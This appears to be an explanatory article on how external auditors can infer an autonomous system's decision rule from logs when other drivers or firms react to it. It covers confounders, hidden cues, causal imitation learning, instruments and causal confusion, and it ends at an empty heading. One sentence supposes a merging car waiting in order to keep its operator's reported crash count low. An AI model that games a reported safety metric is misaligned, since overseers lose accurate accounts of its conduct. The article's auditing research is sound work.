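# Inferring an autonomous system's decision rule from logs when other agents react to it

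## What does an external auditor try to learn from logs, and when do other agents get in the way?

Driverless cars, pricing algorithms and AI agents follow rules that outsiders can rarely read. A crash investigator, regulator or independent evaluator usually has a record of what the system did and some of the circumstances. Inferring a decision rule from logs means using that record to work out the rule that produced the system's actions. Economists have long done this with firms, and engineers with drivers and control systems. The task is harder when people or machines around the system respond to it, because their behaviour also affects the record.

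An external auditor works outside the developer and assesses a system with less access than its engineers have. The system's decision rule, or policy, maps everything it takes in to an action or to the probabilities of its actions. A log is the record of situations and actions that the auditor holds, and it may omit some of the system's inputs. Other agents are the people, firms or machines whose behaviour affects the system's actions or responds to them.

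An automated car on a highway ramp needs to merge in front of a human driver. Just before the automated car decides, the human either eases off or speeds up, which helps determine how long the gap in front of the human's car is when the automated car merges or waits. The human then responds to that choice. Drivers can negotiate this way without speaking. In the driving experiment behind *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), pairs of human participants approached a merge point with no right of way and no means of talking, and settled who went first by how they moved.

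People also adapt to the kind of car they face. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 drivers at intersections in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers met one automated car that always yielded, one that never did, and one that imitated human drivers. In one scenario, the fitted responses showed drivers braking as the yielding or imitating car came close, but accelerating for the car that never yielded, since it would soon be out of the way. A log of such a car therefore partly records how humans respond to its rule.

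Can an auditor separate the two? A structural causal model is a way to try. It is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, and that also fix what happens when someone changes one of them. The merging scene needs four:

- M = f₁(U₁), the human driver's motion before the decision
- G = f₂(M, U₂), the gap
- A = f₃(M, G, U₃), the car's action: merge or wait
- R = f₄(M, G, A, U₄), the human's reaction

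Each U stands for influences outside the model, such as a driver's mood or a random element in the software. The equation for A and the distribution of U₃ together make up the car's decision rule. The equations for M and R include the human drivers' behavior, which also helps to produce G.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. For example, a tester who hires a driver to speed up whenever the automated car approaches replaces the equation for M and leaves the equation for A unchanged. A confounder influences both the system's action and another variable in the analysis, so the association between the two does not accurately reflect their causal link. M is a confounder for an auditor who compares only gaps and merges, because a driver who eases off lengthens the gap and also makes a merge more likely at any given gap.

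A rule is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one candidate. Two rules are observationally equivalent when they would produce the same log, no matter how long it ran.

### Four things an auditor may want

The auditor's least demanding goal is a forecast, such as how often a car will merge in the traffic it already drives in. The auditor can estimate this from past frequencies as long as the traffic stays similar, and the forecast can be very accurate even if the auditor is wrong about the car's decision rule.

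*Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) gives an example. A common model of adaptive cruise control sets the car's acceleration to k₁(s − τv) + k₂(u − v), where s is the gap to the leader, v the car's own speed, u the leader's speed and τ the time gap that the car maintains. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the leader's speed. When the car keeps its target gap behind a leader driving at constant speed, both brackets are zero, so the acceleration is zero whatever the gains. Every pair of gains then predicts the log perfectly, and their predictions do not differ until the leader brakes.

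If the leader varies its speed, the gains nearly always become identifiable again. One exception is when the car starts at its target gap and k₂ equals 1/τ. The car's speed-matching then keeps the gap error at zero whatever the leader does, so k₁ never affects the data.

An auditor who wants to learn the decision rule itself needs more than a model that fits the logs well. Knowing the rule lets the auditor answer questions such as whether a car takes account of a driver who is speeding up, and the rule still holds when other people change how they drive.

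An auditor who knows the decision rule still has to infer the aim behind it, because very different aims can fit the same rule. The merging car might wait for a fast driver to avoid a collision, to keep the ride smooth, or to keep its operator's reported crash count low. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start with an observer who knows the agent's policy, or decision rule, perfectly. They split the policy into a reward, which is the quantity the agent pursues, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Any reward then fits the policy, given a suitable planner. For example, suppose the reward is one for whatever the policy does and zero for anything else. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the policy. So does a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate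 reward, if the reward's sign is reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because these contrived pairs are among the simplest available.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's aim, so an auditor has to add an assumption, usually that the agent is good at pursuing its aim. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. Even then, demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the expert's reward, however many are collected. Demonstrations in two environments can determine it fully if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

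Other agents do cause trouble at this step. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers a firm deciding whether to enter a market where a rival may also be present. The firm acts on an average over what the rival might do, so a payoff that depends on the rival can look identical to one that does not. By the same logic, a car with a large penalty for cutting off fast drivers could behave like one with a moderate penalty for every merge. In the paper's smallest worked case, with two market states and two actions for each firm, recovering the payoffs up to a constant requires three different rival policies and two different laws for how the market evolves, and extra variety in one does not make up for a shortage in the other. The firm's patience is also unknown, and according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of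 how economists estimate such models, observed choices fit any weight on the future between 0 and 1 equally well unless the researcher adds restrictions.

Finally, an auditor tries to predict how the system will behave in new situations. Knowing the system's aim is not enough, because the auditor also has to know what consequences the system's internal model attaches to each action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the agent's aim and that the agent pursues it optimally. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. Two possible internal models agree on every outcome of both treatments in the original population. When a second drug fixes all patients' blood pressure at one level, the treatments succeed in 20 and 80 percent of patients under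 one model, and in 80 and 40 percent under the other. The preferred treatment therefore depends on which model the AI has, and nothing in its earlier behaviour favours either. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something has shifted, and not how, cannot rule out any action.

For the merging car, the equivalent of the second drug might be a road full of trucks that never make room. An auditor with only the old logs needs to know both the car's aim and its internal model to predict what it would do there, while an auditor who could run the software on that road would need neither.

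### Reactions alone do not hide a rule

An auditor can learn the car's rule from a log full of people reacting to the car if the log holds every input to the rule, records what came before each action and what came after, and contains the situations of interest. The frequency of each action given the inputs is then the rule, up to sampling error.

The counts below are invented. They cover the same car with the same software in two different months.

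| Human driver before the decision | Gap | Merges / encounters, month 1 | Merges / encounters, month 6 | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easing off | Long | 392 / 400 | 196 / 200 | 98% in both |
| Easing off | Short | 100 / 200 | 50 / 100 | 50% in both |
| Speeding up | Long | 60 / 100 | 180 / 300 | 60% in both |
| Speeding up | Short | 6 / 300 | 18 / 900 | 2% in both |
| All encounters | | 558 / 1,000 | 444 / 1,500 | 56%, then 30% |

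By month 6 the human drivers have learned that this car tends to give way, and far more of them speed up. The overall share of merges falls from 56 to 30 percent, but the share within each row stays the same (real counts would vary a little). This is because the rule sets the share within each row, while the drivers influence how many encounters fall in each one. Someone who looked only at the overall share might wrongly suspect that a software update had made the car more cautious.

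If the human speeds up after the car has started to edge over, that reaction is an input to the car's next decision. It therefore belongs in a new row, where the same reasoning applies.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a version of this for imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce behaviour from recorded examples. If the imitator's inputs include every direct cause of the demonstrator's action, and no hidden confounder affects that action, then a policy that copies the action frequencies given those inputs achieves the same results as the demonstrator. Economists rely on a similar result for firms that react to each other. In the standard model of *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, each firm's choice probabilities in each state are identifiable despite these reactions, provided that the researcher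 observes everything the firms commonly know and that any hidden factors are private to each firm and independent over time. The firms' payoffs are still not identified, which is the earlier problem of inferring a system's aim.

### Three ways it fails, and a fourth problem

The log may be missing an input to the decision rule. If we delete the human driver's motion from the table and add up the rows that share a gap, the car appears to merge at long gaps 90 percent of the time in month 1 and 75 percent in month 6. An auditor would report that the car's rule had changed, when only the drivers had changed.

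The "every input" requirement also covers whatever the system remembers. In a simulation from *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an automated car accelerates to merge, and the driver behind accelerates half a second later to keep it out. The car revises its estimate of that driver's style and merges ahead of a more cautious driver farther back. That stored estimate is an input to the rule, but a snapshot of positions and speeds at the moment of the merge would omit it.

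The half second also matters because the log may not show actions and reactions in order. With one entry per second, the car's move and the driver's reply can land in the same entry. The auditor then cannot tell whether the car pushes in on drivers who are already speeding up or makes them speed up by pushing in. Those are different rules, and only one is alarming. Broaddus and colleagues worked with 20 frames per second and assumed a human reaction time of half a second, which leaves ten frames between a move and the reply to it.

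Some situations never appear in the log. If no human driver braked hard just as the car began to merge, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the car's rule would be to continue merging or to abort. Other drivers can cause such omissions by adapting to the car. Once they have learned that it never yields, they may stop contesting the gap, and the log then won't show what the car does when someone contests it.

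More data of the same kind fixes none of these three problems. It does help when the inputs are correlated and the sample is too small to separate their effects, which auditors can easily mistake for one of the three. Suppose drivers who speed up almost always close the gap, so only 3 of 1,000 encounters have both a driver who speeds up and a long gap, and the car merges in 2 of those 3. The rule is still identifiable, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the car's merge probability in that case runs from about 9 to 99 percent, so the auditor knows almost nothing about it.

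Liu and Lin examined airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear, to see how well the data could show the effect of Southwest on American's payoffs. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarters, so there were few chances to observe American without it. Even the best-measured effect that depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 units wide on the model's scale, compared with a range of 8.9 for all observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information. Measurement error can also make a decision rule hard to identify. When Wang and colleagues allowed small errors, all four of the car-following models they tested had clearly different settings that produced nearly the same trajectory.

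### What outsiders hold and what developers hold

Outsiders rarely have anything like the table. They usually have video from bystanders or other vehicles, crash reports, and company filings with regulators and courts. Video can show positions and approximate timing, but not the inputs the software received.

In the United States, the main public source on crashes is a reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report specified crashes in which an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was inside the conditions it was designed for, and the written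 narrative. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to keeping the narrative confidential, because researchers would use it to learn how the crash happened.

NHTSA has kept the order as it is. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it describes the reports as "basic information" for picking out crashes that deserve a follow-up, and it declines to require reports of near-misses. That design is sensible for an early-warning system but poor for inferring a rule, because it leaves out merges that force a human to brake hard without contact, as well as the thousands that go smoothly. An auditor with only the crashes has no denominators, and so cannot calculate the share merged for even one row.

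The developer typically has the sensor recordings, the software's own estimates of what nearby drivers would do, and the exact version of the code. With those, its engineers can restore a column missing from the log or run the code on a situation that never came up. Outsiders may struggle to get even the video. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes police records that show officers in metropolitan Phoenix repeatedly asking the robotaxi company Waymo for footage of hit-and-runs involving its cars, and not receiving it. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order, for privacy reasons.

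## What if the system responds to something about other agents that the log omits?

Deleting one column from the merging table made an unchanged rule look as if it had changed between months. A short formula shows how this happens. Write z for the inputs that the log records, l for a cue that the system takes in but the log omits, and x for the action. With unlimited data, the auditor's estimate for recorded inputs z settles at

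P(x | z) = Σₗ rule(x | z, l) · P(l | z)

The first factor on the right is the decision rule, and the second is how often each hidden cue occurs when the recorded inputs are z. If the cue is another driver's horn, light or hand signal, the second factor depends on how other drivers behave. The cue could also be a remote operator's advice to a driverless car. The auditor can estimate only the sum from the log, and many different pairs of factors produce the same sum.

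Suppose a car at a short gap brakes if and only if the lead car's brake light is on, and the log records the gap and the braking but not the light. In one city, with stop-and-go traffic, the light is on in 90 percent of short gaps. In another, where people follow closely at steady speed, it is on in 50 percent. An auditor would therefore estimate the probability of braking at short gaps as 0.9 in the first city and 0.5 in the second. The car follows the same deterministic rule in both cities, but the auditor could easily mistake the difference for two software versions or more cautious tuning in the first city.

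An auditor with data from the first city alone can't tell this car from one that brakes at random in 90 percent of short gaps. Two cities help if the auditor knows that the software is the same in both. An average can't exceed its largest term or fall below its smallest, so some hidden cue must make the car brake at least 90 percent of the time, and another at most 50 percent. If roadside cameras also show how common the brake light is in each city, the auditor can solve for the rule. With r₁ for the braking probability when the light is on and r₀ for when it is off:

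- 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₀ = 0.9
- 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₀ = 0.5

The only solution is r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0. We can find it because drivers in the two cities behave differently and someone measured the difference. If the light were on in 90 percent of short gaps in both cities, the two equations would be identical and would not determine the rule.

### A rule that looks like a coin flip

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case. Drones film a highway from above and record the positions and speeds of cars, Z. A driver chooses an acceleration X, and in doing so also looks at the tail light of the car in front, L, which the drones don't capture. Y is the driver's reward, a score for how well the driver did, which nobody records either. Every variable is 0 or 1, the symbol ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1:

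- L = Z ⊕ U
- X = Z ⊕ ¬L
- Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

Z and U are independent fair coins, so each of the four possible cases makes up a quarter of the data.

| Traffic Z (recorded) | Tail light L (not recorded) | Action X (recorded) | Reward Y (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver picks 1 when traffic and light match and 0 when they don't, and earns the full reward every time. But whichever value Z takes, the action is 1 in half the cases, so in the log the driver appears to choose at random and ignore the traffic.

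An imitator that flips the same coin reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly. Its choices are independent of the light, so it is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while the original earns 1. No other policy based on Z does better, because U alone determines whether light and traffic match, and Z carries no information about U.

Real cues are rarely this well hidden. A brake light, for example, usually comes with a closing gap, which the log records. Still, if a system seems to act at random, an auditor should check what the log omits before concluding that the software randomises. A simulation built from such a log could also make a careful system look reckless.

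### Matching an outcome without recovering the rule

Zhang and colleagues use the name "direct-parents theorem" for their result about copying from every direct cause. A variable's parents in a causal diagram are its direct causes. The theorem doesn't apply to the highway case, because the light is a parent of the action and the imitator doesn't observe it. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so an imitator can sometimes succeed without observing every parent.

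The exact condition is the π-backdoor criterion, where π stands for a policy. The analyst draws the causal diagram and deletes the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between action and outcome must come from shared causes. The analyst then looks for a set of recorded inputs that, once fixed, makes action and outcome independent in this modified diagram. If such a set exists, a policy that copies the action frequencies given those inputs matches the original's outcomes. If none exists, no policy learned from the log is guaranteed to match them based on the diagram alone.

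On the highway, the light affects both the action and the reward, and no recorded variable blocks that route. For predicting brake wear in the two-city example, however, the gap alone satisfies the criterion, because wear depends on how often the car brakes, not on why. A copy that brakes at random in 90 percent of the first city's short gaps would wear out its pads as fast as the original, but it would fail to brake for one brake light in ten.

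Zhang and colleagues call an outcome imitable when a policy computed from the log is sure to match it. This requires less than recovering the rule, and it also differs from knowing what a policy would achieve. If the action affects an unrecorded reward and no hidden cause links the two, copying the action frequencies matches the reward, even though nobody can compute what the reward is. An analyst can also sometimes compute a policy's reward when no policy can match the original's. Suppose a hidden coin flip U sets the driver's action, an intermediate step W equals that action, and the reward is U ⊕ ¬W. If the log records W and the reward, an analyst can work out that every policy that doesn't depend on U earns 0.5, while the original earns 1.

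Recording more variables does not always help. In a simulated highway experiment, Zhang and colleagues recorded the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car on the left. The log omitted a tail light, which influenced both the driver and the car on the left, and the weather, which influenced both the car on the left and the reward. An imitator using only the front car's speed came within 0.0018 of the original driver's reward distribution, measured as the summed difference in probabilities. An imitator using both recorded inputs was off by 0.2937. The car on the left brakes because of the light or the weather, so among cases where it braked, bad weather makes the light a less likely reason. Conditioning on its braking therefore creates an association between light and weather, which produces a false link between action and reward.

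### When the system acts many times

A car makes thousands of decisions on a trip, and each one changes what it faces next. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to sequences of decisions. It starts with a single decision by a driver who reacts to car horns, which a recording system without a microphone doesn't capture. The horn depends entirely on the cars in front, behind and to the side, so an imitator that sees all three can work out when it sounds and match the driver exactly. Without a side camera, the imitator again scores 0.5 against the driver's 1.

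When the log includes all the cameras, the recorded inputs determine the hidden one, honking, which is about the best an auditor can hope for. Even so, the fitted rule depends on the honking habits of the drivers in the log. If drivers in the next town honk less, the system will behave differently there, but the auditor's model will predict no change.

With several decisions, a copy can get every recorded frequency right and still fail. Kumor and colleagues construct a case from two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂:

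- the first action X₁ equals U₁
- the log then records Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂
- the second action X₂ equals Z
- the reward is ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

Each hidden coin enters the reward twice and cancels, so the original system always earns 1. The log shows a coin flip followed by a fixed response to Z. An imitator that copies both earns 0.5, because its own coin flip doesn't match the U₁ that went into Z. The sequential backdoor criterion, the standard test for a series of actions, does not flag this case.

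Kumor and colleagues' replacement, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, starts with the last action and works backwards. It checks each action in a diagram where the copy has taken over all the later ones. The action passes if some recorded inputs remove its non-causal link to the outcome, as before, or if it no longer affects the outcome given what the copy will do later. A sound later action can therefore make up for a wrong earlier one. This helps an imitator but can mislead an auditor, because a model with the wrong rule for the start of a trip may still produce the right result at the end. The criterion is necessary and sufficient once the diagram is known. When it holds, according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary behavioural cloning (supervised learning of a map from recorded states to actions) is enough.

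The set of variables to check grows with every step, so checking them all becomes impractical over a thousand steps. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) replace the full history with a sliding window. They assume that each variable's causes, including hidden ones, lie at most a fixed number of steps back and that the causal structure is the same at every step.

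They tested this on simulated robots in mazes. An ant-like robot with eight degrees of freedom had up to 1,000 steps to reach a goal, and a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom had up to 2,000. The demonstrator received the direction the ant was facing, while the imitators received only the reading of a compass disturbed by a hidden wind. For the humanoid, a vibration sensor disturbed by hidden tremors replaced the velocity of its centre of mass. After training, the wind or tremors followed a different pattern.

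Tagor and colleagues ran four imitation methods in two versions each, one using every recorded variable and the other leaving out the compass or vibration sensor, as the criterion requires. Two of the methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, were new to this causal setting, and both let the learner practise in the simulator. Causal SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's steps and 0 for its own, then applies reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn estimates action values that would explain the demonstrator's choices. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

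| Task | Demonstrator | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Best method using every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Leaving out the compass changed the ant's results substantially. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence, since even the demonstrator rarely finished it and the results of 8.0 and 5.0 each have a standard error of more than two points.

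For an auditor, the training curves matter more than the success rates. While the wind followed its original pattern, the versions with and without the compass scored about the same, so checking a fitted rule against a held-back part of the same log would not have revealed the difference. The success rates measure how often a system reaches the goal, not how closely it follows the demonstrator's rule. In the medium ant maze, Causal SQIL reached the goal more often than its demonstrator, which an exact copy would not do.

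All of these methods start from a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables. The researchers had one because they built their simulators, but an external auditor has to get one from the developer or assume one.

### A hidden factor that stays fixed for a whole trip

An auditor can exploit the fact that some hidden factors stay constant over time. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down on a road that looks clear. The forecast is the same throughout the trip. If the auditor analyses each trip separately, the action frequencies in each recorded situation give the rule for that trip's forecast, without averaging over forecasts. The auditor would see from the log that the same car behaves differently between groups of trips, but not that the hidden factor is a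 forecast.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that logs alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The proof requires infinitely many trips, each infinitely long and each visiting every combination of situation and action infinitely often. A car that always stops at red lights breaks the last condition. Their practical method requires less, but to infer the hidden factor it relies on data that the imitator gathers by acting in the environment, which an auditor with only logs can't collect.

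A regional software setting could well stay fixed for a trip, while a brake light goes on and off during it. Another driver's temper may last for a whole encounter, but that is only a few seconds, far too short to count frequencies.

Hidden factors of this kind can also mislead auditors who train a model on the log and let it act in a simulator. In one example from Vuorio and colleagues, a player faces five slot machines. One pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The player knows which machine is the good one and picks it 60 percent of the time. A model trained on these sequences correctly learns that the machine chosen so far is probably the good one. When the model plays by itself, it chooses its first machine at random and then tends to stick with it, because it treats its own past choices as if an informed player had made them.

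*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker version. A stock trader with private information buys before every rise and sells before every fall. A model trained without that information predicts a profit whatever it does, because every recorded trade made one. If rises and falls are equally common, it then loses on half its trades. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the model already predicts the trader as well as it can. The slot-machine model needs a different fix, which is to draw conclusions about the hidden factor from how often the machines pay out and not treat its own choices as evidence.

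### Past states as instruments

Another way to deal with hidden influences, used in economics, is to find an instrument. This is a variable that shifts an input of the rule, is unrelated to the hidden influences on the action, and affects the action only through that input. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) look for instruments in earlier entries in the log.

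One of their examples is a drone pilot on a windy day. The pilot tries to fly straight, and gusts push the drone off course for more than one step at a time. With s for the state, a for the recorded action, π for the pilot's rule, T for the physics and u for the gusts:

- sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, π(sₜ₋₁) + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)
- aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The gust uₜ₋₁ appears in both lines. It moves the state and the action together, so a plain regression of action on state mixes some of the wind's effect into the estimate of the pilot's rule. The earlier state sₜ₋₁ came before that gust and is unrelated to it, but it helps determine sₜ. Among moments with the same earlier state, the gusts average to zero, so the average action equals the average of the rule over the states that followed. If everything is linear and has mean zero, the slope of the rule is E[sₜ₋₁aₜ] / E[sₜ₋₁sₜ], where E denotes an average over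 the log.

Swamy and colleagues note that if the regression and instrument-based estimates differ greatly on a large log, hidden noise is probably present. The difference in each state estimates the noise's average effect there. An auditor can make this comparison without knowing what the hidden influence is.

Wind is a simpler problem than a brake light because gusts disturb the pilot's actions, whereas the car responds to the light when it decides what to do. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles both problems at once. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that is missing from the data. Operating costs that the staff don't know at the time then raise or lower the final price. Seasons and events are hidden cues in the sense of the averaging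 formula, and the costs are noise, like the wind.

Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the action and that noise values k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as the instrument. They look for a policy πₕ, based on the full history hₜ, that satisfies

E[aₜ − πₕ(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The DML-IL algorithm first fits a model that generates the most recent k steps from the older history. It then fits the policy to those generated steps, which removes the correlation caused by the shared noise.

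In the pricing simulation and on three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closer to the expert than the other methods. On the pricing task, ordinary cloning earned little more than random choices. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise persisted for 20 steps and hidden demand changed about every 30, DML-IL did about as well as a method that ignored hidden demand, because a history 20 steps old contains little information about current demand.

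The method recovers πₕ(hₜ) = E[π(sₜ, cueₜ) | hₜ], the rule averaged over the hidden cues, weighted by their probability given the history. This is the earlier averaging formula with history in place of z. The instrument removes the effect of operating costs but not the effect of the seasons. A long history can narrow the average, since past prices and demand give information about the season, but it separates the rule from the cues only if it fully determines them.

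### When other agents remember

Shao and colleagues' proof that history is a valid instrument uses a causal diagram in which earlier states and actions have no influence on later noise, and Swamy and colleagues' equations make the same assumption. This is reasonable for a drone flying in wind, because the wind doesn't depend on how the drone flew a moment ago. But other drivers may well remember how a car drove and react to it, in which case the car's earlier actions do influence later noise.

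An invented example shows the damage. Let sₜ be the gap, measured from its average, and let hₜ now stand for the part of the car's action that responds to a neighbour flashing their headlights, which the log omits. The neighbour flashes in reaction to the previous gap. To keep the sums short, the car's own effect on the gap is left out:

- sₜ = 0.5sₜ₋₁ + eₜ
- hₜ = 0.2sₜ₋₁ + wₜ
- aₜ = 0.5sₜ + hₜ

Here eₜ and wₜ are fresh, independent noise. The car's true response to the gap is 0.5. Plain regression of action on gap gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 0.1 too high. Using the previous gap as an instrument to correct this gives 0.5 + 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.9, which makes the error four times as large.

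The usual remedy for this kind of invalid instrument is to use an older one. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden influences that persist over several actions, such as a driver's distraction. It shows that recent states are then invalid instruments, but a state from before the influence began still works. Using an older instrument doesn't help in the headlight example, because every older gap affects the neighbour's flashing through later gaps. The estimate stays at 0.9 however old the instrument is.

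Zeng and colleagues also offer a test for choosing the instrument. The auditor subtracts the fitted rule from the action and checks whether the remainder is independent of the past state. They prove that the test can't work when everything is linear and all noise is Gaussian, because every candidate then passes, valid or not. The test does work with non-Gaussian noise in their model, but that model assumes the hidden influences don't react to past states. In the headlight example, the remainder is aₜ − 0.9sₜ, which simplifies to wₜ − 0.4eₜ. This is independent of every earlier gap, whatever the noise distribution, so the wrong rule passes the test.

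The auditor might be able to use an instrument that no driver influences. In traffic, this might be a signal on a fixed timer, well upstream and out of the car's sight, since it bunches the cars that arrive later. Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series*, study such instruments in linear models where the system's actions may feed back into its inputs. They prove that an instrument generally gives wrong answers if the auditor ignores memory in the process, because the instrument's current value is correlated with its older values, which affect the action by other routes. Including those older values, or the previous action, corrects this. But their model also assumes that the hidden influence evolves on its own, and a neighbour who flashes because of an earlier gap violates that assumption.

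Past states remain usable as instruments if other agents' memories affect the system only through current inputs that the log records. For example, a driver the car cut off a minute ago may now speed up to block it. This does no harm if the log records the driver's speed. But the instrument fails if the driver's annoyance affects the car through a signal the log omits, such as headlights, a horn or a message between vehicles.

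An auditor who suspects this could regress the action on both the current and the previous gap. In the headlight example, this gives coefficients of 0.5 on the current gap and 0.2 on the previous one, and predicts the car's action as well as possible without the headlights. Shao and colleagues' history-based policy targets the same expression here. But the 0.2 has two explanations. The car may have no memory and react to the headlights of a neighbour who does, or it may store the previous gap and ignore headlights, with wₜ as a random element in its software. The two cars produce the same log as long as neighbours keep their habits. To tell them apart, someone has to record the headlights or change how the neighbours use them.

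## If every input is logged, can the auditor tell which one drives the action?

Suppose the log now records everything the car takes in, including headlights. If the inputs vary separately, the auditor can identify the rule by holding all but one fixed and checking whether the action changes. But in real traffic, many inputs rarely change alone. Within a second, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car slows, its brake light comes on and someone across the road starts to walk. A model fitted to such a log can predict the car's braking very well from an event that didn't cause it.

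Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem when they trained networks to imitate drivers. Causal confusion is a learned model's reliance on a variable that accompanies an action without causing it. The idea comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), whose main example is a car with a brake light on the dashboard. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, but one receives the whole view and the other a view with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the masked view drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on. Since the light comes on because the driver brakes, nothing triggers this network to start braking.

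The error barely lowers the rule's accuracy on the recordings. Say the car stops once a minute and the log has ten entries per second. A rule that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous entry is wrong twice in 600 entries, once when the driver starts to brake and once when the driver lets go, so it is about 99.7 percent accurate. An auditor should therefore check a fitted model separately on the entries where the action changes.

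### More inputs, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version, the learner also received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. In the other, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no symbol. Learners with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

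They also cite another group's driving experiment in a realistic video game. Giving a network the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out recordings, but the car then drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the experiment's distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation in both).

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train one network to act on any subset of the inputs by switching inputs off at random during training. With n inputs, the network contains 2ⁿ candidate policies. They then choose among these through targeted interventions, either by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states where the candidates disagree most or by running candidates in the environment and comparing their total rewards.

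Running candidates on MountainCar and Hopper identified the true causes within tens of episodes. GAIL, an established method that also trains in the simulator, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. DAgger, which repeatedly queries the demonstrator about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for similar rewards. On the Atari games, running candidates helped but querying the demonstrator didn't. The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. When the researchers blended MountainCar's three inputs into one another, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165.

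An auditor who has only a log cannot intervene in either way. De Haan and colleagues also tried a standard test for finding causes from recordings alone. It checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would lead someone to conclude that none of the three was a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action completely determine the true causes, the car's current position and speed, which therefore add no information. Much of a real car's motion is nearly as predictable from one log entry to the next, so the same test could easily mislead someone auditing a real car.

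### Cars that don't restart and robots that repeat themselves

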